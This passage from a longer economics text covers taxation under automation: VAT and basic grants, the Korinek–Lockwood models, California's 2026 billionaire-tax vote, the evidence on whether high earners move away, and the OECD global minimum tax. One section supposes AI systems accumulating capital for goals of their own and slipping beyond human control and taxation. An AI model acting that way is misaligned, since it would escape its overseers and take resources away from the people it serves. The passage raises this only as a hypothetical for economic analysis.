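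But this VAT does not fund a welfare state, because the grants use up all the revenue. If half the revenue went to pensions and health care instead, the grant would be 6. The household without a job would gain 4 and the pensioner 2, while the clerk would lose 2. A government can't use the same money to cut contributions, balance its budget and pay grants, and Germany used its 2007 VAT increase for the first two.

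Germany already compensates some households in another way. Basic benefits and the tax-free income allowance rise with prices, as Mengden points out, so people on low incomes automatically recover part of any VAT rise. Pensions generally follow wages, so pensioners do not get this automatic protection.

### When nobody works

Contributions raise nothing once machines do all the work, and a wage tax reaches its limit well before then. Korinek and Lockwood model an economy in which output depends only on capital. In their model, a consumption tax is a pure tax on the wealth people start with. It cannot discourage work, because nobody works, and it still does not change the reward for saving.

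Suppose ten people in the 100-person economy own all the machines. After replacing worn-out equipment, they receive the whole income of 1,000 and spend all of it. The other ninety have nothing. The government charges VAT and pays everyone the same grant. The table shows what each person can buy at pre-tax prices.

| VAT rate | Each owner | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | 70 | 3.3 |
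| 100% | 55 | 5 |
| 300% | 32.5 | 7.5 |
| 900% | 19 | 9 |

An equal division would give everyone 10. Raising the tax rate brings each person closer to that amount, but no rate achieves it exactly. At a rate of 100 per cent, a person without machines can buy half as much as the average worker earned before automation.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that moving to consumption taxes would be much of a shock. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and Americans can deduct many kinds of saving from taxable income, which makes their income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households. Weinzierl expects the necessary rates to be fairly low in a world of abundance.

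The VAT rate needed depends on how much the economy produces. If output grew tenfold to 10,000, a VAT of only 10 per cent would let each of the ninety buy goods worth 9.1, almost as much as the old average wage. If output stayed at 1,000, buying the same amount would require a rate of more than 900 per cent.

Rates that high would fail, for reasons Korinek and Lockwood themselves give. Buyers and sellers would have a strong reason to trade in secret, and collecting the tax would cost more. People would also do more for themselves. Suppose a meal from a robot kitchen costs 10 and its ingredients cost 4, so cooking at home saves 6. With VAT at 300 per cent, the meal costs 40 and the ingredients 16, so cooking saves 24, and people with plenty of free time would cook even though the machine does it better.

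The harm from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so tripling the rate makes the harm about nine times as large. Korinek and Lockwood suggest two remedies. The government could tax some goods more heavily than others, such as cooking ingredients and other goods that people use in time-consuming activities. It could also tax the return on capital, though this would discourage some saving.

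### Can people without jobs pay a consumption tax?

Contrary to a common objection, a consumption tax would still have something to tax if people without jobs couldn't buy anything, because owners would still spend. In the table, when there are no grants, owners buy the entire output of 1,000, and a 50 per cent VAT raises 500. When the government pays out the 500 as grants, the ninety become customers too. Total spending stays the same, but machines make more basic goods, such as bread, and fewer luxuries, such as yachts.

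The objection is right that grants can't sustain the tax by themselves. At a VAT rate of 50 per cent, a third of everything people spend goes to the government. If it pays out 100 in grants, only 33 comes back when people spend the money. Paying out that 33 brings back 11, and paying out the 11 brings back 4. The owners' spending has to supply the rest.

How much the owners spend therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the ten owners together spend 200 a year, including tax, and put the rest of their money into new machines.

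| VAT at 50% | Owners spend everything | Owners spend 200 |
|---|---|---|
| VAT revenue | 500 | 95 |
| Grant per person | 5 | 0.95 |
| Goods bought by the ninety | 300 | 57 |
| Goods bought by the owners | 700 | 133 |
| New machines | 0 | 810 |

The economy is equally productive in both columns, but the grant falls by four fifths. In principle the government loses nothing, because saving only postpones the tax. An owner who invests 100 at 5 per cent can spend 163 after ten years, and the VAT grows in proportion. The government could borrow against that future revenue and pay the grants now.

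Lenders would have to believe that the owners would eventually spend the money at home. An owner who moved abroad would pay VAT there instead, and some owners might have more than they could ever spend. A tax on capital income would raise revenue as owners earned their returns, although it would discourage investment. A public fund that held shares would receive dividends without having to wait for private owners to spend.

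Weinzierl thinks the displacement of workers is a bigger problem than how to tax consumption, and doubts that a basic income would be enough. The alternative would be to use the tax revenue to subsidise work, including tasks that people find meaningful but that pay nothing today. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Juelfs that supports tying payments to work only if the work benefits other people, or benefits workers in ways they fail to take into account. Otherwise people are better off choosing freely whether to work. The choice between a subsidy and a grant makes little difference to the amount of tax required, since both cost the same if they pay people the same.

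### When AI systems keep the output

In Korinek and Lockwood's later stage, AI systems reinvest most of what they earn. This could happen because a few owners already have everything they want, or because AI systems gather resources for goals of their own. The model assumes the extreme case, in which an AI system owns all the capital, uses part of its output for purposes the government can't tax, and reinvests the rest. People live entirely on tax revenue.

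The government then has to decide how much to take each year, much as a forester decides how many trees to cut. Taking more gives people more now but leaves less to grow. In the simplest version, the best rate is

1 − b

where b is the value people place on consumption a year from now relative to consumption today. If they value next year's consumption at 96 per cent of this year's, the rate is 4 per cent. How fast the capital grows doesn't affect the answer. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people richer later, which gives them less reason to wait, and the two effects cancel out.

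At a rate of 4 per cent, the tax can take a much larger share of a year's growth, because it falls on the whole stock of capital as well as the year's output. Suppose capital of 1,000 grows to 1,200 in a year, after deducting what the AI system uses for itself. The tax is 48, which is 24 per cent of the year's growth.

If people are less willing to accept less now in exchange for more later, the best rate in Korinek and Lockwood's example rises to almost 11 per cent. People then get 127 in the first year instead of 48, but capital grows by 7 per cent a year instead of 15. From the fifteenth year on, they would have received more each year under the lower rate.

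Corporate income tax could be a starting point, since it already taxes companies rather than individuals. It would need a broader base, because deductions for depreciation and interest now shield much of the normal return from tax, and the later stage requires taxing that return.

Weinzierl considers two very different futures. In one, people still control the AI systems, and taxing capital is less radical than economic theory implies. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and company profits, and Weinzierl argues that these taxes help the public see the economic system as legitimate. That benefit could outweigh the lost investment, especially when the owners of AI have become enormously rich.

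Weinzierl asks why AI systems that people no longer control would let anyone tax them. The model doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the government can collect any tax it sets. If people did lose control, the best tax rate would matter much less than who could enforce it.

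## High earners who can leave: California's 2026 vote and the evidence on migration

In November 2026 Californians rejected a one-time tax on billionaires' wealth, banned new taxes of that kind, and made higher income tax rates for the top 2 per cent of taxpayers permanent. The main argument against the wealth tax was that billionaires would leave. Any welfare state that depends on a few very productive people or a few owners faces the same threat.

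| Measure | What it does | Estimated revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 40 | Taxes billionaires' wealth once, at 5% | Tens of billions of dollars in total | Rejected by 52% |
| Proposition 42 | Bans new state taxes on financial assets and other personal property | Possibly less in future | Approved by 51.3% |
| Proposition 3 | Keeps top income tax rates of 10.3–12.3% instead of letting them fall to 9.3% | $5–15 billion a year | Approved |

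The revenue estimates come from the state Legislative Analyst's work in the official voter guide. The results come from ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) and Lost Coast Outpost's *Tax the Rich -- Sometimes. California Voters Sent Mixed Signals With Ballot Measures* (2026).

Proposition 40 would have taxed a billionaire's worldwide wealth, except for real estate, pensions and a few other items. Ninety per cent of the revenue would have gone to health care to offset federal cuts. The rate would have risen from zero at $1 billion to 5 per cent at $1.1 billion and applied to the whole fortune, according to *PROP 40*, a voter guide from the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research institute at Stanford. Someone whose wealth grew from $1 billion to $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million, more than half of the gain.

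Proposition 3 concerns the tax rates on income above about $371,000 for a single person. The people who pay these rates account for about half of the state's income tax revenue, according to the California Secretary of State's *Provides Permanent Funding for Schools and Health Care*. Much of their income depends on the stock market, so the rates could raise $5 billion in a weak year and $15 billion in a strong one.

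### A residence date already in the past

Proposition 40 applied to people who lived in California on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote and about five weeks after its backers published the final text. Moving after that date would not have avoided the tax. Moving in time was also difficult, because a Californian who buys a house in Florida remains a California taxpayer until they cut most of their personal and business ties to California.

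The date was also a legal weak point. The California Tax Foundation's *Proposition 40 White Paper Describes Wealth Tax Measure's Drafting Errors* (2026) called the residence and valuation rules "constitutionally unsound". Proposition 42 now restricts retroactive taxes of every kind, according to the California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*, so the state would struggle to backdate a new income tax in the same way. Only another ballot measure can undo the ban on new state personal property taxes, so California would probably need one before it could tax the assets that AI systems accumulate, a tax Korinek and Lockwood suggest for the distant future.

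### Would the tax have made money?

Supporters expected the tax to raise $100 billion, a figure from an expert report by Brian Galle, David Gamage, Emmanuel Saez and Darien Shanske on ITEP's website. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) updates the estimate, starting from 250 billionaires with a combined wealth of $2.3 trillion. Five per cent of that, less a tenth for avoidance, is about $104 billion. Saez, who co-wrote both estimates, gave the campaign unpaid advice on designing the tax.

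The Hoover Institution's first estimate, by Joshua Rauh and four colleagues, was $40 billion. According to its voter guide, at least six billionaires left before the deadline, including Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and took about $536 billion of taxable wealth with them. Boll and colleagues think Brin was still a resident, because he works at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in Silicon Valley and reportedly spends half his time in California. They accept that Page might have left in time, and their estimate falls to $89 billion if he and three others did. Page accounts for most of the drop.

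The two groups disagree even more about the income tax that California would lose. The Hoover Institution calculates that the state would end up $25 billion worse off, so it values the lost income tax at $65 billion. According to Boll and colleagues, the Hoover model treats the loss as permanent and uses a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, which makes the total 67 times the annual loss. This implies an annual loss of about $1 billion, close to the Legislative Analyst's estimate of "less than $1 billion per year" in the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*.

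The table combines each group's figures with both views of how long the loss would last. For Boll and colleagues, it uses their more cautious case, in which four billionaires escape the wealth tax, three more leave later, and the state loses $0.51 billion in income tax a year.

| Net gain to California | Income tax loss lasts 5 years | Income tax loss is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Boll and colleagues | +$86 billion | +$55 billion |
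| Hoover Institution | +$35 billion | −$25 billion |

The tax loses money only if Hoover is right about both who has left and how long the losses would last. Later revisions to the Hoover estimate made the result worse, with revenue of about $30 billion and a net loss of about $39 billion.

*The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act* assumes the losses are permanent, arguing that a state that has taxed wealth once can't credibly promise never to do it again. Billionaires have some reason to agree, since Proposition 3 makes permanent an income tax rise that voters first approved as a temporary measure in 2012. But if people leave because they expect more wealth taxes, an estimate should also count the revenue from those later taxes, and Hoover's counts only the losses.

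Boll and colleagues' figures have a different weakness. They estimate that departures cost California little because the richest people pay so little income tax, but those people could owe far more if they later sold shares. Page and Brin paid no Californian income tax on their Alphabet wealth in 2019, 2020 or 2023, because they sold no shares and received no dividends or pay. If one of them moved to Florida and then sold shares with a gain of $10 billion, California would lose $1.3 billion in tax that it could have collected had he stayed.

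In a third estimate, Jared Walczak of the California Tax Foundation puts the cost of departures at more than $3.5 billion a year (CalTax, *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion*). City Journal gives a range of $3.53 billion to $4.49 billion, including sales and other taxes. Walczak's estimate looks too high, because Boll and colleagues estimate that all of California's billionaires together pay $3.2 billion a year in state income tax. They say Walczak assumed taxable income rises in line with wealth, which overstates the tax that Page, Brin and Meta's founder Mark Zuckerberg pay on their company wealth by a factor of six.

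California would lose far more income tax if most of its high earners left than if most of its billionaires did. By City Journal's figures, households with incomes above $5 million supply about 21 per cent of the state's income tax, while billionaires supply 2.4 per cent.

### What $333 million bought

One committee that opposed Proposition 40 and supported Proposition 42 raised more than $333 million. Nearly a third came from Brin, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). A CalMatters analysis carried by Lost Coast Outpost puts the opponents' funds at $378 million. Supporters of Proposition 40 raised about a tenth as much.

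The donors' spending was small compared with what the tax would have cost them. The tax's supporters put Brin's fortune at nearly $300 billion, so he would have owed nearly $15 billion. Spending $100 million made financial sense for him if it raised the chance of defeat by even one percentage point. If the state had instead collected the same $104 billion from its 19 million income tax filers, each would have paid about $5,500. Those filers would have had far more votes than the donors, but none would have had a reason to spend $100 million on a campaign.

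Other factors besides money contributed to the defeat. Governor Gavin Newsom, the largest teachers' union and Planned Parenthood all opposed the tax. It reserved almost all the revenue for health care, so other public services stood to lose if billionaires left and stopped paying income tax. Political scientist Thad Kousser told CalMatters this was "an unforced error". Voters also had to make sense of two rival measures that billionaires had put on the ballot to cancel the tax. Support fell by six points in the last two months of the campaign.

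On the same day, voters in Washington state rejected Initiative 645, which would have repealed a new 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million. OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep 'millionaires tax' after election night returns* (2026) notes that the state's voters had not voted for an income tax since 1932. The tax takes effect in 2029, according to *WA initiatives saw mixed results, while progress prevailed nationwide* (Young-Flynn, 2026). The campaign group Americans For Tax Fairness (2026) says it should raise $3.1 billion in its first year. Colorado's voters approved a rate of 8.4 per cent on income above $1 million.

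Washington's tax is easier to escape than California's would have been, because a millionaire who moves away stops owing it on most future income. But its opponents spent much less campaigning against it. It also falls on far more people, who owe it only in years when they have the income to pay it. The number of people a tax falls on therefore matters politically as well as financially, because when there are fewer of them, each gains more by defeating it.

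### When one taxpayer in five leaves

In the 100-person economy, a 30 per cent levy on output of 1,000 pays for the welfare state. Before automation, sixty workers earn 10 each. If one leaves and output falls by 10, the levy has to rise only to 30.3 per cent. After automation, when five people earn 108 each, one departure raises the levy much more. The table assumes that each departure reduces output by 108 and that the welfare bill stays at 300.

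| Top earners who leave | Output | Levy on output needed | Total wages | Wage tax needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 30% | 600 | 50% |
| 1 | 892 | 33.6% | 492 | 61% |
| 2 | 784 | 38.3% | 384 | 78% |
| 3 | 676 | 44.4% | 276 | 109% |

The levy is less affected by departures because it also covers the owners' income, which the table assumes stays in the country. Under either tax, each departure raises the rate for those who remain and gives them more reason to leave. Output falls by less if someone else can do the leaver's job, but a worker who could be replaced would probably not have been earning 108.

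The five also gain bargaining power. Under the 50 per cent wage tax, each pays 54. If one threatens to leave, the government loses less by halving that person's tax, which gives up 27, than by losing all 54. But if all five threaten to leave and get the same deal, it loses 135, almost half the welfare bill. Other countries can offer newcomers similar discounts.

### The top tax rate that raises the most

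Economists have a formula for how far a government can raise the top tax rate before revenue starts to fall. Suppose a government is considering raising its tax rate on income above $1 million from 50 to 51 per cent, and people above that line earn $3 million on average.

1. If nobody reacts, each top earner pays an extra 1 per cent of $2 million, or $20,000.
2. Top earners used to keep 50 cents of each extra dollar and now keep 49, which is 2 per cent less. If the elasticity of reported income is 0.25, they report 0.5 per cent less income, or $15,000. The government loses half of that, $7,500.
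3. If the elasticity of the number of top earners is 0.5, 1 per cent of them leave. Each was paying $1 million on income above the line, so the loss is $10,000 for every top earner there was at the start.
4. The government gains $20,000 and loses $17,500, so the increase is still worthwhile, but only just. Gains and losses balance at a rate of about 53 per cent.

In general, revenue peaks at a rate of

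1 ÷ (1 + ae + m)

where e is the elasticity of reported income and m the elasticity of the number of top earners, both in response to the share of income they keep. The letter a measures how thin the top tail of incomes is. It equals the average income above the line divided by the amount by which that average exceeds the line, here 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5. The table shows the result when e is 0.25.

| a | Average income above a line of $1 million | m = 0 | m = 0.5 | m = 1 |
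|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 million | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| 1.5 | $3 million | 73% | 53% | 42% |
| 1.3 | $4.3 million | 75% | 55% | 43% |

Greater concentration lowers a and raises the best rate, because more of the top earners' income lies above the line. Boll and colleagues find that a is typically 1.5 for large fortunes and 1.3 for those of California's billionaires. But this raises the best rate by only a couple of percentage points, while raising m from 0 to 1 cuts it by about thirty. If automation made top earners richer and also more attractive to other countries, the second effect would easily outweigh the first.

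The rates in the table combine all taxes on the top slice of income, including contributions and taxes on what people buy. They are slightly too high because someone who leaves also stops paying tax on the first million.

An American state loses only its own tax when somebody leaves, so the calculation is different. If the federal government takes 41 per cent of top pay, the state raises the most revenue with a top rate of 0.59 ÷ (1 + ae + m). With a at 1.5 and e at 0.25, that rate is 25 per cent if m is 1 and 17 per cent if m is 2. California's top rate of 13.3 per cent, which includes a surcharge on incomes above $1 million, would be too high to maximise revenue only if m were above 3.

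High earners who stay may reduce revenue more than those who leave. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu used Californian tax returns to study the 2012 tax rise that Proposition 3 has now made permanent. In the following year, an extra 0.8 per cent of taxpayers in the top bracket left. The state lost about 45 per cent of the revenue it expected from the rise, mostly because those who stayed reported less income. That is a much stronger response than an elasticity of 0.25 implies, but the state still collected more than half of the expected revenue.

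### Who moves because of tax

Footballers are a good test of whether high earners move in response to tax, because clubs in different countries compete for them, their contracts are short, and where they play is recorded. *Taxation and International Migration of Superstars* (2013), by Henrik Kleven, Camille Landais and Emmanuel Saez, follows players in the top leagues of 14 European countries from 1985. It examines the effects of a 1995 court ruling that freed players to move within the EU, ordinary changes in top tax rates, and special tax schemes for foreigners, such as Spain's "Beckham law", which let newcomers pay 24 per cent instead of a top rate above 40 per cent.

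When players kept 10 per cent more of their pay, the number of foreign players in a country rose by about 10 per cent and the number of home players by about 1.5 per cent (elasticities of roughly 1 and 0.15). Most top earners in most countries are not foreign, so the foreign-player elasticity is a poor guide to how the tax base as a whole would respond.

Kleven, Landais, Saez and Esben Schultz found an even stronger response among foreigners in Denmark. From 1991, Denmark let highly paid newcomers pay a flat tax of 30 per cent, later 25 per cent, for up to three years instead of a top rate of around 60 per cent. Only people above a pay threshold qualified, so the study compared them with foreigners just below it. The scheme doubled the number of highly paid foreigners relative to the comparison group, which implies an elasticity between 1.5 and 2.

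With those values for m, and the same a and e as before, the formula gives a best rate for foreigners of 30 to 35 per cent, close to what Denmark charged. The scheme therefore made sense for Denmark, but less so for Europe as a whole, because many of the people it attracted would otherwise have paid more tax elsewhere. If all countries set one rate together, nobody could move to escape it, so m would be zero and the best rate would be 73 per cent.

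The best single rate depends heavily on the mix of natives and foreigners. If a tenth of top earners respond like the foreigners in Denmark and the rest like home footballers, m is about 0.3 and the best rate is 59 per cent. If half respond like the foreigners, m is almost 1 and the rate drops to 43 per cent. Leading AI researchers, many of whom have already changed countries once, may resemble the foreigners more than a typical doctor or lawyer does.

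Wealthy owners seem less willing to leave their country. Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and colleagues studied Swedish and Danish records from the years when both countries cut and then abolished their wealth taxes. They estimate that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point eventually reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 per cent. When a business owner leaves, employment at the firm falls by about a third, but so few leave that total employment drops by only about 0.02 per cent.

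Moving within a country is easier than moving abroad. Boll and colleagues review two studies that suggest a one-point wealth tax reduces the local tax base by about 10 per cent through migration. In Spain, every region except Madrid introduced a wealth tax, and the number of wealthy taxpayers in Madrid then rose by 7.5 per cent relative to other regions. In Switzerland, a difference of one percentage point in wealth tax rates between cantons reduced the tax base by 43 per cent, but only about a quarter of that reduction came from people moving. In the United States, Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson estimate that state estate taxes led to a 35 per cent fall in the number of very rich people dying in the states that had them.

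Based on evidence from Spain and Switzerland, an annual 1 per cent wealth tax on California's billionaires would collect 88 per cent of what it would raise if nobody moved. Of the 12 points lost, ten are wealth tax and two are income tax. If migration were the only problem, revenue would keep rising until the tax rate reached about 10 per cent. But an annual tax also reduces the fortunes being taxed, which lowers the revenue-maximising rate to 3.8 per cent.

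An average of this kind is much less useful when four people own 41 per cent of the taxable wealth. California would lose either very little of its tax base or, if Page or Brin left, more than 10 per cent at once. The Spanish and Swiss studies cover millionaires rather than billionaires, and they cannot show how four particular people will behave.

### Norway and Britain

Norway raised its top wealth tax rate from 0.85 to 1.1 per cent in 2022 and increased its tax on dividends. More than thirty very rich Norwegians left that year, more than in the previous 13 years combined, according to the newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv*. One was the industrialist Kjell Inge Røkke, who had been paying about 175 million kroner a year in tax before he moved to Switzerland.

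The timing strongly suggests that people left because of tax, but it doesn't show which tax. Late in 2022 the government also closed a loophole in its exit tax, and people who expected tougher rules had a reason to hurry. Some of those who left in 2022 might have gone later anyway. The Scandinavian study covers a longer period and many more people, so it is a better guide to the lasting effect, though not to what happens when the very richest follow one another abroad.

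Britain's reform affected people who were already internationally mobile. Non-doms, residents whose permanent home was legally abroad, could avoid British tax on foreign income by keeping it outside the country. The government abolished this arrangement on 6 April 2025. New arrivals now pay no tax on foreign income for four years, then pay like everybody else. People who have lived in Britain for ten years also face inheritance tax on their worldwide assets.

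The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, expected the changes to raise about £34 billion over five years. It assumed that 12 per cent of affected non-doms would leave, rising to 25 per cent among those who kept assets in trusts. Evidence from an earlier reform suggests these rates may have been too high. Arun Advani, David Burgherr and Andy Summers found that only a few per cent of those affected left after Britain withdrew the same advantage from long-term residents in 2017. But the 2025 reform went further, particularly on inheritance tax.

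Tax returns for the first year under the new rules are not due until 31 January 2027, so nobody has a full count yet. The consultancy Henley & Partners forecast that Britain would lose 16,500 millionaires in 2025. Its figures rely heavily on the work locations people list in online profiles, which are poor evidence of where they live and even worse evidence of where they pay tax.

### Moves on paper

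Some people leave a tax system while hardly moving. In Spain, taxpayers sometimes claim to live in a second home in Madrid when they live elsewhere. Oracle's founder Larry Ellison declared Florida his home in May 2023, but *Forbes* listed him as a Californian until January 2026. Similarly, three quarters of the missing wealth in the Swiss study disappeared from the tax base without anyone changing canton.

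Whether people move their work or only their tax residence matters for the choice of tax. When an engineer moves abroad, the country loses the engineer's output and the tax on it. But if a factory owner changes only their tax residence, the factory, its workers and its output stay. A tax on the owner's wealth or investment income then loses its base, while a levy on value added raises as much as before. Norway lost Røkke's personal taxes when he left, but his companies' Norwegian operations kept paying wages and company taxes there.

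This is an advantage of taxing output where it is produced. A payroll contribution has the same advantage, because employers normally pay it where people work. But neither tax applies once an engineer takes a job abroad, and stricter checks on second homes won't change that.

### Following people who leave

Countries have three main ways to tax people who move away. The most common is an exit tax, which treats a person as having sold their assets on the day they leave. Suppose a founder's shares cost 10 and are now worth 110, and the tax on gains is 30 per cent. Selling at home would cost the founder 30 in tax. The founder could avoid this by first moving to a country that doesn't tax gains, but under an exit tax would owe the same 30 on leaving.

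American states don't charge such a tax, and a single move can cost them a lot of revenue. Jeff Bezos announced a move from Washington state to Florida in November 2023 and sold about $8.5 billion of Amazon shares early in 2024. He would have owed Washington nearly $600 million on the sale under its 7 per cent capital gains tax. Bezos said he was moving for family and his space company, Blue Origin. Washington lost the revenue even if tax was not the deciding reason.

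An exit tax has several weak points:

- **Cash.** The founder owes 30 without having sold anything. Norway now lets people pay over twelve years, which is kinder but means the government has to collect from abroad.
- **Waiting.** Norway's exit tax used to lapse if the owner lived abroad for five years without selling. It closed this loophole in 2022.
- **Free movement.** In 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled against a French exit tax because it discouraged people from moving within the EU. Governments there now have to take care over when and how they demand payment.
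- **Leaving early.** Eduardo Saverin, a co-founder of Facebook, gave up US citizenship in 2011, before the company sold shares to the public. An exit tax can't reach gains that come later.
- **Pay.** An engineer who earns a high salary and owns few assets owes almost nothing on leaving, however much tax the country loses in future.

The last weakness matters most if automation makes a few workers extremely well paid. An exit tax applies to gains made before a person leaves, so it suits the case where the money from automation goes to owners.

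A second method is trailing residence, where a country keeps taxing people for some years after they leave. Britain's inheritance tax now follows long-term residents for three to ten years. Sweden can tax former residents' gains on shares for up to ten years. People can't avoid these taxes with a short stay abroad, but they can wait out the period, and tax treaties often give the new country the right to tax instead. Proposition 40's fixed date had a similar effect for a single tax, since a billionaire who left in February 2026 would still have owed it.

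The third method is to tax citizens wherever they live, as the United States does. An American in Monaco still files a federal tax return and can deduct income tax paid abroad from the American bill. Foreign banks report Americans' accounts to the US authorities. Those who renounce their citizenship face an exit tax if they are worth at least $2 million or have paid a lot of income tax. For somebody with a $300 billion fortune made up almost entirely of unrealised gains, the exit tax at the top rate of 23.8 per cent would be about $70 billion, nearly five times what they would have owed under Proposition 40.

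Federal taxes are much harder for rich Americans to escape than state taxes. A Californian who moves to Texas can avoid future California taxes but still owes the same federal tax. This is a good reason to tax a concentrated group at the federal level. Boll and colleagues also argue that a large annual wealth tax would be difficult to run at any lower level.

Citizenship-based taxation also has gaps. It can't tax unrealised gains, so a billionaire who never sells assets may pay little, whether living at home or abroad. It doesn't cover foreign engineers on temporary visas, who can go home without paying an exit tax. Smaller countries would struggle to copy it, because foreign banks cooperate with the United States largely to keep their access to American markets. It also applies only to people, so a company can still move its profits abroad while its owners and engineers stay where they are.

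## Profits that can be booked abroad: the global minimum tax and its gaps

Companies can move profits abroad by arranging payments within the group so that profit appears in a country with lower taxes. Economists call this profit shifting.

Suppose a firm sells AI services worth 100 to households at home. It buys nothing from unrelated companies and pays wages of 20, so its value added is 100 and its profit is 80. Without changing its work or customers, it then starts paying a royalty of 70 a year to a foreign affiliate, a company in the same group, for the right to use the AI model. If the firm can deduct the royalty like any other purchase, its value added falls to 30 and its profit to 10.

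| Tax | Base | Revenue at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Value-added levy, no royalty | 100 | 10 |
| Levy, royalty deducted | 30 | 3 |
| Levy, deduction denied | 100 | 10 |
| Levy, royalty deducted but taxed as it leaves | 30 + 70 | 10 |
| VAT on the final sale | 100 | 10 |

The last three rows raise the same amount, but each has its own weakness.

Denying the deduction for royalties would fit a value-added levy fairly well. The Austrian plan already kept interest and rent in the base, and a royalty is also a payment for the use of capital. But the group could stop charging a royalty and bill the firm 70 for cloud computing or technical support instead. Denying deductions for all payments to affiliates would also raise the tax on a carmaker that buys real parts from its own factory in another country, which may already tax the same value added.

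A withholding tax is a tax on the royalty as it leaves the country, which the firm deducts from the payment and sends to the government. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* notes that tax treaties commonly cap such taxes at rates from low single digits to the mid-teens. EU law generally forbids them on royalties between associated companies in different member states. If the rate is zero, the government again collects 3. The tax is also charged on the whole royalty, with no deduction for the affiliate's costs. If the affiliate spends 60 of the 70 on developing the model, a 10 per cent withholding tax takes 7 of its profit of 10.

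The royalty doesn't affect VAT because it doesn't change what households pay. But VAT only taxes sales to customers at home, so if the firm sold everything abroad, VAT would raise nothing, while the weakened levy would still raise 3.

The base should sometimes fall to 30. If engineers in California built the model, most of the 70 is American output, and a tax on home output should exclude it. But if the firm's own staff built the model and the group then transferred the rights to a company with two employees in Bermuda, the 70 is home output. Tax officials are supposed to check the royalty against the price that independent companies would agree on, but for a unique AI model there may be no such price.

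### How the 15 per cent minimum works

The main international response is a minimum tax on the profits of large multinationals, which the OECD brokered in 2021 and the first countries applied in 2024. It covers groups with annual revenue above €750 million. The calculation for each country has four steps:

1. Divide the profit taxes the group pays in that country by its profit there. This gives the effective tax rate.
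2. If the rate is below 15 per cent, the difference is the top-up rate.
3. Subtract an allowance for real activity from the profit. Under the OECD's model rules, the allowance for 2026 is 9.4 per cent of payroll plus 7.4 per cent of the value of tangible assets such as buildings and machines. Both percentages fall to 5 by 2033.
4. Multiply what is left by the top-up rate.

Suppose the affiliate pays its staff 10 out of the 70 it receives, leaving a profit of 60. It has offices and equipment worth 10 and pays local tax of 3. Its effective rate is 5 per cent, so the top-up rate is 10 per cent. The allowance is only about 1.7, so the top-up is 10 per cent of 58.3, or 5.8. A factory with the same profit but a large payroll and expensive machinery would owe less.

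The affiliate's own country can collect the 5.8 first, if it has a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country of the group's parent company can collect it, and if that country doesn't act either, other countries where the group operates can collect it, as Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) explains. The country where the firm sells its AI services, which lost the 70 from its tax base, may therefore get nothing.

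It still benefits indirectly, because the group gains less by shifting profit. At home, the group would have paid 15 in tax on the 60, at a rate of 25 per cent. The minimum tax raises what it pays after shifting the profit from 3 to 8.8, which reduces its saving from 12 to 6.2.

A new levy on value added would undo much of the minimum tax's effect on profit shifting. When a multinational moves a dollar of profit from a country with a 25 per cent tax to one where it pays the 15 per cent minimum, it saves 10 cents. If the home country adds a 10 per cent levy on value added, which firms can deduct from taxable profit, the tax at home rises to 32.5 cents and moving the dollar saves 17.5 cents. Payroll contributions create no such incentive, because a firm can't book its wages in Bermuda while its staff work elsewhere. A government that replaces them with a levy on value added therefore needs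 stricter rules on payments to affiliates.

### The American exemption

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump declared that the global deal had no force in the United States. Congress then considered a retaliatory measure, section 899, that would have put heavy taxes on American income flowing to countries that applied the minimum tax to American groups. Under this pressure, the G7 agreed in June 2025 to exempt these groups from two of the three collection rules, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), and 147 countries and territories adopted the arrangement on 5 January 2026. Only the United States qualified at that point, according to the accounting network RSM. A review is due by 2029, according to the law firm Skadden (2026).

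Under the exemption, neither a parent company's country nor third countries can top up an American group's tax. Domestic top-up taxes still apply, as Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* explains. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, at 14 per cent, but it is based on a group's average tax rate worldwide rather than its rate in each country.

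Suppose an American group earns 100 in a country without profit tax and another 100 in Germany, where it pays 30 in tax. Its average rate is 15 per cent, so it owes nothing more at home. A French group with the same profits would owe about 15 on the untaxed 100. But if the first country has a domestic top-up tax, both groups pay that 15 there. By January, 46 jurisdictions had such a tax, including most of those with low or no profit tax. Bruegel concludes that the deal gives American companies an advantage but preserves the minimum tax.

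A bigger gap may be inside the United States, where other countries can no longer top up the tax on American groups' domestic profits either. ITEP's *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts, Corporate America Paid Less* finds that 706 large American corporations paid federal income tax of 10.4 per cent on $1.88 trillion of US profits in 2025. Raising that rate to 15 per cent would bring in about $86 billion. This only roughly indicates the gap, because the minimum tax also counts state taxes and some tax that companies owe later.

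The January agreement also lets every country offer more tax breaks for real economic activity without triggering a top-up tax. A company can exclude breaks worth up to 5.5 per cent of its payroll or depreciation, or 1 per cent of its tangible assets. Poorer countries, which the minimum tax was partly meant to protect from tax competition, may come under pressure to offer these breaks again.

### What the tax has raised

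The OECD has published one estimate based on what companies did and several based on models. The table uses figures from Thomas's July 2026 report for Reuters, EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026), and Michel's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (2026).

| Estimate | Extra revenue worldwide, per year | Share of corporate tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
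| Forecast from early 2024 | $155–192 billion | 6.5–8.1% |
| First year, from company accounts | $90–124 billion | 2.4–3.4% |
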